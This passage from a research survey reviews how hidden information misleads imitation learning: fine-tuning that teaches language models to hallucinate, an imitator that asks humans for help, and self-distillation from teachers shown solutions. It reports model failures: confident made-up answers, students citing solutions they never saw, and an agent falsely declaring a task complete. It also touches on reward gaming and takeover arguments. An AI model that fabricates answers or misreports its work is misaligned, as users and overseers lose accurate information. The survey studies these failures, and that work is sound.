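In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the doctor's reasons no longer influence the choice. This makes the trial an intervention in the sense used for the two-box game. Its result can be the opposite of what the records suggest. Kallus and Zhou give the example of hormone therapy after the menopause, which a large observational study associated with 40–50% less coronary heart disease. Researchers running a parallel trial had to stop the hormone treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously more common among the women who received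 it, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

Kallus and Zhou had data from both an observational study and a trial, so they could train policies on the first and check them against the second. Ordinary methods, which assume no hidden confounders, produced harmful policies. Kallus and Zhou's cautious method improved on the baseline for a variety of possible treatment effects. Although the data were partly simulated, this is better evidence than most studies of hidden confounding can offer, because the check did not depend on the choices of doctors or patients.

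A trial can compare only the options assigned to its groups. If a coin decided who was treated in the invented example, 17% of the treated and 25% of the untreated would die, and the hospital would learn that treating everyone is better than treating no one. To learn that the doctor does better than either, it would need a third group of patients for whom the doctor decides, 15% of whom would die.

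## Language models trained on answers from people who knew more

Developers usually build chat assistants in two stages. In pre-training, a base model learns to predict a huge collection of text and picks up facts from it. In supervised fine-tuning, which is a form of behavioural cloning, it learns to copy example answers written by human annotators or by other models. An annotator may answer from memory or look something up. The training data records the question and her answer but not how she knew it, just as a hospital chart may omit how the patient looked.

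### Gao's argument and Schulman's

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, starts from the fact that a demonstrator may know more than the model or less. People with more common sense than the model ask fewer questions about everyday matters than the model should. A clone asks at their rate, so it often has to act without facts that they had. Gao describes what it does then with a standard identity:

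P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the human's action and h is what she knew. Drawing an action from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. Gao's main worry is that this "fails silently", because nothing in the output shows that the model guessed. The same thing happens when the model has all the information but is worse than the human at using it. For example, if it is bad at mental arithmetic, it will still use a calculator only as often as the annotators did.

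John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a language model to answer questions when it lacks the facts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For example, the fine-tuning data might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". A base model that already has this fact learns to state it, but one that lacks the fact learns to answer anyway. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often, because it holds fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, raised the same possibility while asking why chat models need more than demonstrations.

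An annotator may instead know less than the model. If she writes "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold the answer. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can make a network withhold information. Gao describes a model that collects information it doesn't need and then ignores it, so its decision is no better than the human's. Gao thinks this is less dangerous, although it could mislead people about what the model can do.

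### A birthday

Suppose annotators answer questions about the birthdays of little-known people. They remember 90% of the dates and write "I don't know" for the rest. The model has none of these dates and no way to predict which ones the annotators remembered. It minimises its prediction error by saying "I don't know" 10% of the time and naming each of the 365 dates with probability 0.9/365, or about 0.25%.

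The model matches the distribution of the annotators' answers exactly, but only one in 365 of the dates it names is right. A model that answered "I don't know" 90% of the time would be far more honest, but its training loss (−log p) would be higher, at 7.4 rather than 5.6.

The model is uncertain, so it gives each of 365 dates a small probability, but a user sees only one date drawn from them, such as "12 May", worded as if by someone who remembers it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. In a longer answer, the model might have based further claims on the wrong date.

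Kalai and colleagues explain such errors without any mismatch between annotator and model. They prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof shows that, roughly, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether an unfamiliar one is correct. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

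A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the text. The proof therefore explains why a base model produces false statements, regardless of what the writers knew. Gao and Schulman explain why fine-tuning might teach it to answer when it should admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues add that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right is worth making, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing even if annotators don't.

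### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the base model with ten different sets of examples and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

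The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them made it less accurate. One version was trained only on unknown facts. At the best stopping point, it correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right. By the time it had learned the whole training set, it correctly answered only 55.8% of them. Across all the versions, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question missing from the training set, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

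Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same damage in newer models but a different cause. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 which countries invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If the model were learning a habit of making up answers, both kinds should do similar harm. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. At 10,000 facts, the harm rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places. The new facts seem to have interfered with old ones stored in a similar way.

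This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Gao or Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Gao and Schulman are concerned with questions it could never answer. A model might also learn to make up answers about random codes without doing the same for ordinary names.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) test the original argument more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar, which is the distribution of answers that minimizes total loss on its unfamiliar training examples. In the birthday example, this guess is a distribution over the 365 dates and "I don't know".

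Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split. When the unfamiliar training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, its guesses were too.

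In an experiment on trivia questions, researchers replaced the answers to training examples unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know", and the model then said this more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model said it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model therefore learned when to abstain because the labels matched the gaps in its own knowledge. An annotator can't produce that match by writing "I don't know" wherever she herself doesn't know the answer.

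Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a similar test on long answers, using a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They divided the training answers into separate claims and checked which ones the base model could recall. They then built three training sets from the same questions, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people:

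| Factual claims in training that the base model knew | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The other two were also trained on many examples of answering without knowledge, which fits Schulman's argument. The comparison isn't perfect, since it covers only one small model and the first training set had more claims per answer.

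### Changing the labels, the rewards or the input

Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. When they replaced the answers to those with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. Out of every hundred questions, it therefore got about 36 right instead of 43, and 22 wrong instead of 57. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

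A long answer can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, so it has to be filtered claim by claim. Becker and colleagues asked the base model five questions about each claim in a training answer, sampled two replies to each question, and removed the claim if the model couldn't recall it consistently. This kept 79% of the factual claims. On the biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36% to 56%. By their figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused to write about 252 of the 500 people. In a test of following instructions, it also refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of these were the mirror case again, requests for creative writing that needed no special knowledge.

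Simply training the model on its own answers did not help, because those contain guesses too. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% accuracy by training only on the facts the model knew best, compared with 43.6% from facts it recalled only some of the time. The right labels also depend on the base model, so a developer would have to redo them for each new model.

Rewards avoid this problem because the model gives its own answers and learns from the results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if

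p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Vempala proposes this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about his work with Kalai. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when it scored 0.

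According to The Decoder, Schulman wanted to use demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. OLMo 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, provides some evidence for this approach. Becker and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 52% after two further stages, which used preferences and rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 229.

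Long answers still have to be checked, often by a reward model, a second network trained to score them. The reward model can suffer from the same mismatch. Kang and colleagues trained one on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model, with labels showing which claims were true. Some of the true claims were unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. They trained another on answers from the base model it was built from, whose claims on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to score such claims low. In generated biographies, 53% of the facts were true using the first reward model and 64% using the second, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

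Gao agrees that rewards encourage calibration but warns that a model may learn to score well in ways its designers didn't want. Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the cloned model. Gao points out that the usual penalty discourages better calibration as much as any other change, and suggests looking for one that penalizes calibration improvements only lightly.

Giving a model the annotator's sources supplies the fact it lacks, whereas relabelling and rewards teach it to admit that it lacks the fact. If an annotator looked up a birthday, the developer can add the page she used to the training input, so that the model learns to take the date from the page. The model then needs a search tool when it is in use, and it has to learn when to search. If annotators looked up only one birthday in ten because they remembered the others, a model that imitates them will also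 search one time in ten. Gao doubts that anyone could write down everything people take for granted, and the model won't identify what is missing.

### An imitator that asks for help

The failure would be less dangerous if the imitator asked a human whenever it was unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that does this and prove limits on what can go wrong. It starts with a list of policies the human might be following, each with a prior weight w(π). After each step it updates the weights:

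w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × product of π(aₖ | history before k), over the steps k where the human chose the action

The imitator follows the intervening rule from the two-box game, keeping its own actions in the history but never counting them as evidence about the human's policy.

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of the policies that still have substantial weight. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator asks the human. Suppose two policies remain, one that brakes 10% of the time and one that brakes 30% of the time. The imitator brakes 10% of the time, drives on 70% of the time, and asks 20% of the time. It asks less often as the policies come to agree.

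Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rarer and that, with high probability, any event that would be very unlikely with the human in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control. Unlike most earlier theory, their proof doesn't require an environment that restarts after mistakes. In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible policies. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, which was roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left.

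The general bounds are much weaker than this result. In the restaurant example with equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768. The proof also requires the human's true policy to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

When the human has private information, the most important assumption is that every policy on the list depends only on the history she and the imitator share. The guarantee about unlikely events also requires the environment to be "fair", meaning that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. The siren example breaks this condition, because driving on is always safe when the driver chooses it but not always when the imitator does.

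In that example, the imitator would soon learn that the driver brakes at one corner in ten, and all the likely policies would then give braking a probability of 0.1. Since the imitator asks when it is unsure how often the human takes an action, it would almost stop asking, even though it still couldn't tell whether an ambulance was coming. It would brake at random, as the siren clone does.

### Is it safe to copy capable people?

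The main safety argument for imitation is that a good imitator will rarely do anything its demonstrators wouldn't, while a system trained to maximise a reward may discover harmful methods that no person would use. Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which are about some part of the system taking control to pursue its own goals.

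Hidden knowledge creates a different danger. Suppose an engineer deletes old databases only after phoning each owner to confirm that the database is a spare copy, and the recordings show her commands but not her calls. If she deleted 30 of 100 similar-looking databases, a model cloned from the recordings will delete about 30 in 100 at random, including some that people need. Its commands will look like hers, but she would not have deleted those databases. Gao expects this problem to persist in superhuman systems, since cloning never rewards calibration, and worries about an agent that silently adds false assumptions to its reasoning.

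The best reply is that developers can choose the conditions under which people give demonstrations. If the engineer has only the screen and messaging tool that the model will have, she must message the owner and wait for an answer. The recordings then capture her caution, and the clone can learn to ask. Mistakes from ignorance are also easier to contain than deliberate harm, because a system that deletes the wrong database by accident has no reason to also destroy the backups.

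This reply is strong when the missing information comes through a channel that the developer can close or record. It is weaker when the information is something people already know. An engineer who sees only the screen still has her experience and common sense, so she will ask about fewer things than the model needs to. Developers can test whether a base model recalls a birthday, but they can't test for an assumption that nobody has thought to write down. Rewards could teach the model to ask about what it doesn't know, but the more rewards change its behaviour, the less its developers can rely on the argument that it will only do what people do.

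## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

Developers who train a language model in mathematics or programming often have a worked solution to each problem. On-policy self-distillation uses these solutions to give the model feedback on its own attempts, instead of training it to imitate the solutions. As in the driving simulators, the feedback comes from a better-informed teacher, but here the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the solution.

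Robert and Qader describe the procedure step by step. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt, which the program usually cuts off at 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it gives every possible next token a probability, and so does the student, which can't see the solution. Training then changes the student to reduce the difference between the two:

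KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives one signal for the whole attempt.

In early results on competition mathematics, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning. It used one short attempt per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, it raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best point in training. Robert and Qader warn that a single AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points, and that scores can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds.

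### The average of the informed teachers

Let Z be everything the student can see at some position, R the hidden solution and A the teacher's next token. As in the driving simulators, the best imitation is an average over the informed teachers, here p*(a | Z) = E[q(a | Z, R) | Z]. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this by splitting the expected loss of any student p into two parts:

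E[KL(q ‖ p)] = E[KL(q ‖ p*)] + KL(p* ‖ p)

Training can bring the second part to zero by making p equal to p*. The first part doesn't depend on the student, so neither more training nor a larger student can reduce it. It equals the conditional mutual information I(A; R | Z), which measures how much the solution reveals about the teacher's next token to someone who already knows Z. Yang, Qin and colleagues had proved the same result some months earlier in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026).

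For example, suppose a problem can be solved by factoring or with a formula, and half of the reference solutions use each method. When the student has to choose a method, the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to the one in its solution and 0.1 to the other. Averaged over the two solutions, each method gets 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The teacher's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the unavoidable loss is 0.53 bits. A student that gave factoring a probability of 0.9 would match the teacher perfectly half the time, but its average loss would be 1.27 bits.

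This loss is harmless because both methods work. But if the student has to state the answer and considers 7 and 12 equally likely, it should check its work. The teacher has the answer and writes it down, so the teachers' average behavior is to write 7 half the time and 12 the other half, without checking.

Hossain and colleagues point out that each training problem has only one reference solution, so a capable enough student could in principle infer it from the problem. The theorem applies to whatever the student can't infer. It also uses a simplified loss. In practice, developers cap how much each token can contribute to the loss, and some measure KL in the other direction, which makes the best student a geometric average of the teachers instead of an arithmetic one.

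### Why the student's own attempts don't close the gap

As with DAgger and the siren, the teacher's advice on the student's own attempts still depends on something the student can't see. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that even a teacher that never fails may teach the student nothing.

In their example, the student must write a string of T identical digits, either all 0s or all 1s. It picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or once in 512 attempts when T is 10. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and recommends its last digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string, all the digits would match, so it would always succeed.

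At any position in the student's attempt, however, the last digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the earlier digits were. The average of the teachers therefore gives each digit a probability of one half. The student already does the same, so training changes nothing. The unavoidable loss is one bit per digit.

The student doesn't need hidden information for this task, since it could write either digit and then repeat it. As with the three doors, cloning would work better here. When the teacher writes the strings, the first digit reveals all the others, so a clone would learn to repeat it.

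### What the student does copy

Averaging cancels out advice that differs from one solution to another, but it keeps whatever the informed teachers have in common, such as their confidence. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 problems that it sometimes solved. They counted ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

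| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An earlier response written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop is due to shorter responses. Per thousand tokens, the count fell from about 14 to 5.

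They then fine-tuned the model on 800 responses written with the full solution in view, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.79% to 20.21%. When fine-tuned instead on 800 responses written without the solution, it scored 51.04%. Every response in both sets was correct, so the larger drop came from how the model had reached the answers.

The guided responses were also about six times shorter, so the model might have done worse because it had learned to write less. To test the effect of the words more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning and penalised the ten uncertainty words, even in correct attempts. Its accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the responses got shorter here too, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less. The two may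 be hard to separate, because "wait" often begins a check.

On-policy self-distillation from a teacher shown the full solution lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. The damage was greater when the teacher was updated along with the student, probably because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher, which then made the student more confident still.

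Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found that accuracy in mathematics and coding generally declined over 300 training steps while responses got longer. The method can therefore fail without making responses short and overconfident.

Some students refer to a solution that was not in their prompt. One of Yang and colleagues' models, working on a statistics question, wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'", contradicting its own calculation. Such references became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell.

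In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found that students referred to "the given solution" when they had not been given one. Seeing the full solution raised the share of problems the teacher solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%, and seeing a plan of the solution raised it to 99.4%. But students trained with either kind of teacher scored 56% on AIME 2025, below the original model's 66%.

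Yang and colleagues blame the individual training updates. Each update pulls the student towards a particular solution. These effects cancel out on average, but they can accumulate during training and lead the student to associate problems with solutions it can't see. This may help explain the later decline in accuracy. The references to a solution have a simpler explanation: a teacher may use the phrase "the reference solution" whatever the solution contains, so averaging doesn't remove it.

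The same habit does more damage when a model takes actions. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose teacher had instructions to fetch a user's music recommendations and count the artists. Without the instructions, the trained agent copied the teacher's quick two-step pattern but fetched playlists instead of recommendations. It declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted an unassigned variable.

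### Where self-distillation helps

Self-distillation beat reinforcement learning in chemistry and produced much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues note that the 2,400 chemistry questions came from only six types, which appeared in both the training and test sets. The mathematics training set had about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used unfamiliar ones. When they trained a model on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, it quickly learned to solve them with responses up to eight times shorter, but it got worse on new problems.

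This fits the averaging theorem. If every question belongs to a familiar type, the student can learn the procedure that the solutions follow, and little of what the teacher uses remains hidden from the student. Expressions of doubt then mostly add length without helping the student.

Agents can also benefit when they can look up the missing information. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train small models on the behaviour of stronger ones whose developers publish the actions but hide the reasoning. They turned the stronger model's successful runs into three kinds of hint: the tools it had used with their exact inputs, the tool names alone, or a summary written by the model in training.

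Their method, π-Distill, trains one network to act both with the hint, as teacher, and without it, as student. It maximises

α × (teacher's objective) + (1 − α) × (student's objective)

where α sets the balance between the two. The teacher earns a reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for behaviour that the student would be unlikely to produce. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, giving more weight to those that earned a high reward, but without seeing the hint.

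Penaloza and colleagues tested this method on trip planning and on customer service for a simulated shop. It beat the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when the supervised stage had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. The gains carried over to other tool-use tasks. The method probably works because the student can recover much of what is in the hint. If the hint contains a customer's order number, for instance, the student can ask for an email address and look the order up.

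In mathematics, it is less clear that students learn from the solution at all. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) studied three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on or off. Access to the solution raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 1% to 64% on a set of problems it almost never solved alone. But when shown the solution, the models flagged at most about a quarter of the mistakes in students' attempts.

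The largest gains came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student had thinking turned off. In that setting, a teacher without the solution worked at least as well as one that had it. At 4 billion parameters, students of the uninformed teacher scored 15 points higher than students of the informed one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode.

When both teacher and student used thinking mode, standard self-distillation left the student 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained model. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution text alone, scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained model. Without the solution, the teacher would be identical to the student and teach it nothing, so these gains are good evidence that a hidden solution can help slightly.

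### Less revealing hints

One remedy is to reveal less of the solution, if the unavoidable loss grows with what the solution reveals. Following work in robotics, Robert and Qader suggest that a hint is safe when the student could reconstruct it from what it sees, and they rank the bare final answer as the riskiest hint. They cite a comparison in which training with the final answer gave a score of 59.5, no hint gave 63.0, and hints about the steps, without the calculations, gave 71.3. The teacher in that comparison was a stronger model, so the ranking may not hold for self-distillation. In Du and colleagues' tests, a plan harmed students as much as a full solution did.

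Du and colleagues therefore break each solution into steps and show the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and those that come directly after. They also give less weight to advice the student finds very predictable, and to very surprising advice, which usually relied on the hidden solution. Averaged over four competitions, the student solved 72.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with standard self-distillation. *MASS* (2026) instead averages over versions of the solution with different parts masked and keeps only the corrections it classifies as reliable.

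### Choosing which attempts to supervise

To see where the teacher has an advantage, Hossain and colleagues cut off attempts by the 1.7-billion-parameter model at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. It reached the right answer from failed attempts 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. From successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher is therefore most useful where its advice depends most on information the student lacks. About 72% of the attempts used in standard training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit.

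Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem and trains the student only on the shortest correct one. In place of the solution, the teacher sees another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one. These are the gains over the untrained model, in points, averaged over three competitions:

| Model size | Standard self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.05 | 3.64 |
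| 4 billion | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.14 | 3.19 |

The standard method's gains may not shrink with model size as quickly as this table suggests. In a longer run with more problems, it gained about 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters. OASIS generated about 16 times as many tokens at the smallest size, and the results at the two larger sizes come from single training runs.

OASIS narrows the gap by removing most of the teacher's private information, so its success doesn't show that students can learn from hidden solutions. The student also learns nothing from problems where all eight attempts fail. Robert and Qader cite an analysis with the opposite recommendation, which found that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts and adds little but noise to successful ones.

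### Training the teacher for its student

Feng and colleagues keep the failed attempts but change the teacher. They show that the teacher's advice helps if, on average, it favours tokens that make the student more likely to succeed when continuing alone. A2D adjusts driving experts on the same principle.

In this method, the teacher sees the student's whole attempt as well as the solution. On correct attempts, the teacher learns to agree with the student. On failed ones, it learns to find a successful continuation that the student might plausibly have written. The student then trains on the teacher's output as usual. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 48.4% on three competitions, compared with 42.8% for standard self-distillation. Showing the teacher the whole attempt or training the teacher added less than 0.6 points when done alone. In a single run at 4 billion parameters,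 the full method gained only 0.8 points.

This method and π-Distill both train the teacher to stay close to what the student could do, but they need a way to check answers or completed tasks. With such a check, the reward can also determine what the student learns.

Yang and colleagues use the reward to determine whether the tokens in an attempt become more or less likely, and the informed teacher only to adjust by how much. This raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests with images from 51.5% to 56.2%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 53.9%, and self-distillation reached 52.5%. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two standard forms of self-distillation scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

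Su and colleagues train without the teacher's probabilities. When most of an agent's attempts at a task fail, another model writes it a short instruction, and the agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards the successful attempts, with the instruction still in the prompt. When tested without instructions, these agents scored 7% to 58% higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning alone.

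The improvement carries over to attempts without the instruction because the instruction usually determines only one or two steps. In 78% of the successful guided attempts examined, only one step accounted for a fifth or more of the instruction's influence. The agent could have produced most of the other steps on its own, and rewarding them makes them more likely even without the instruction. An instruction that determined every step would produce more successes in training but teach the agent little it could use on its own.
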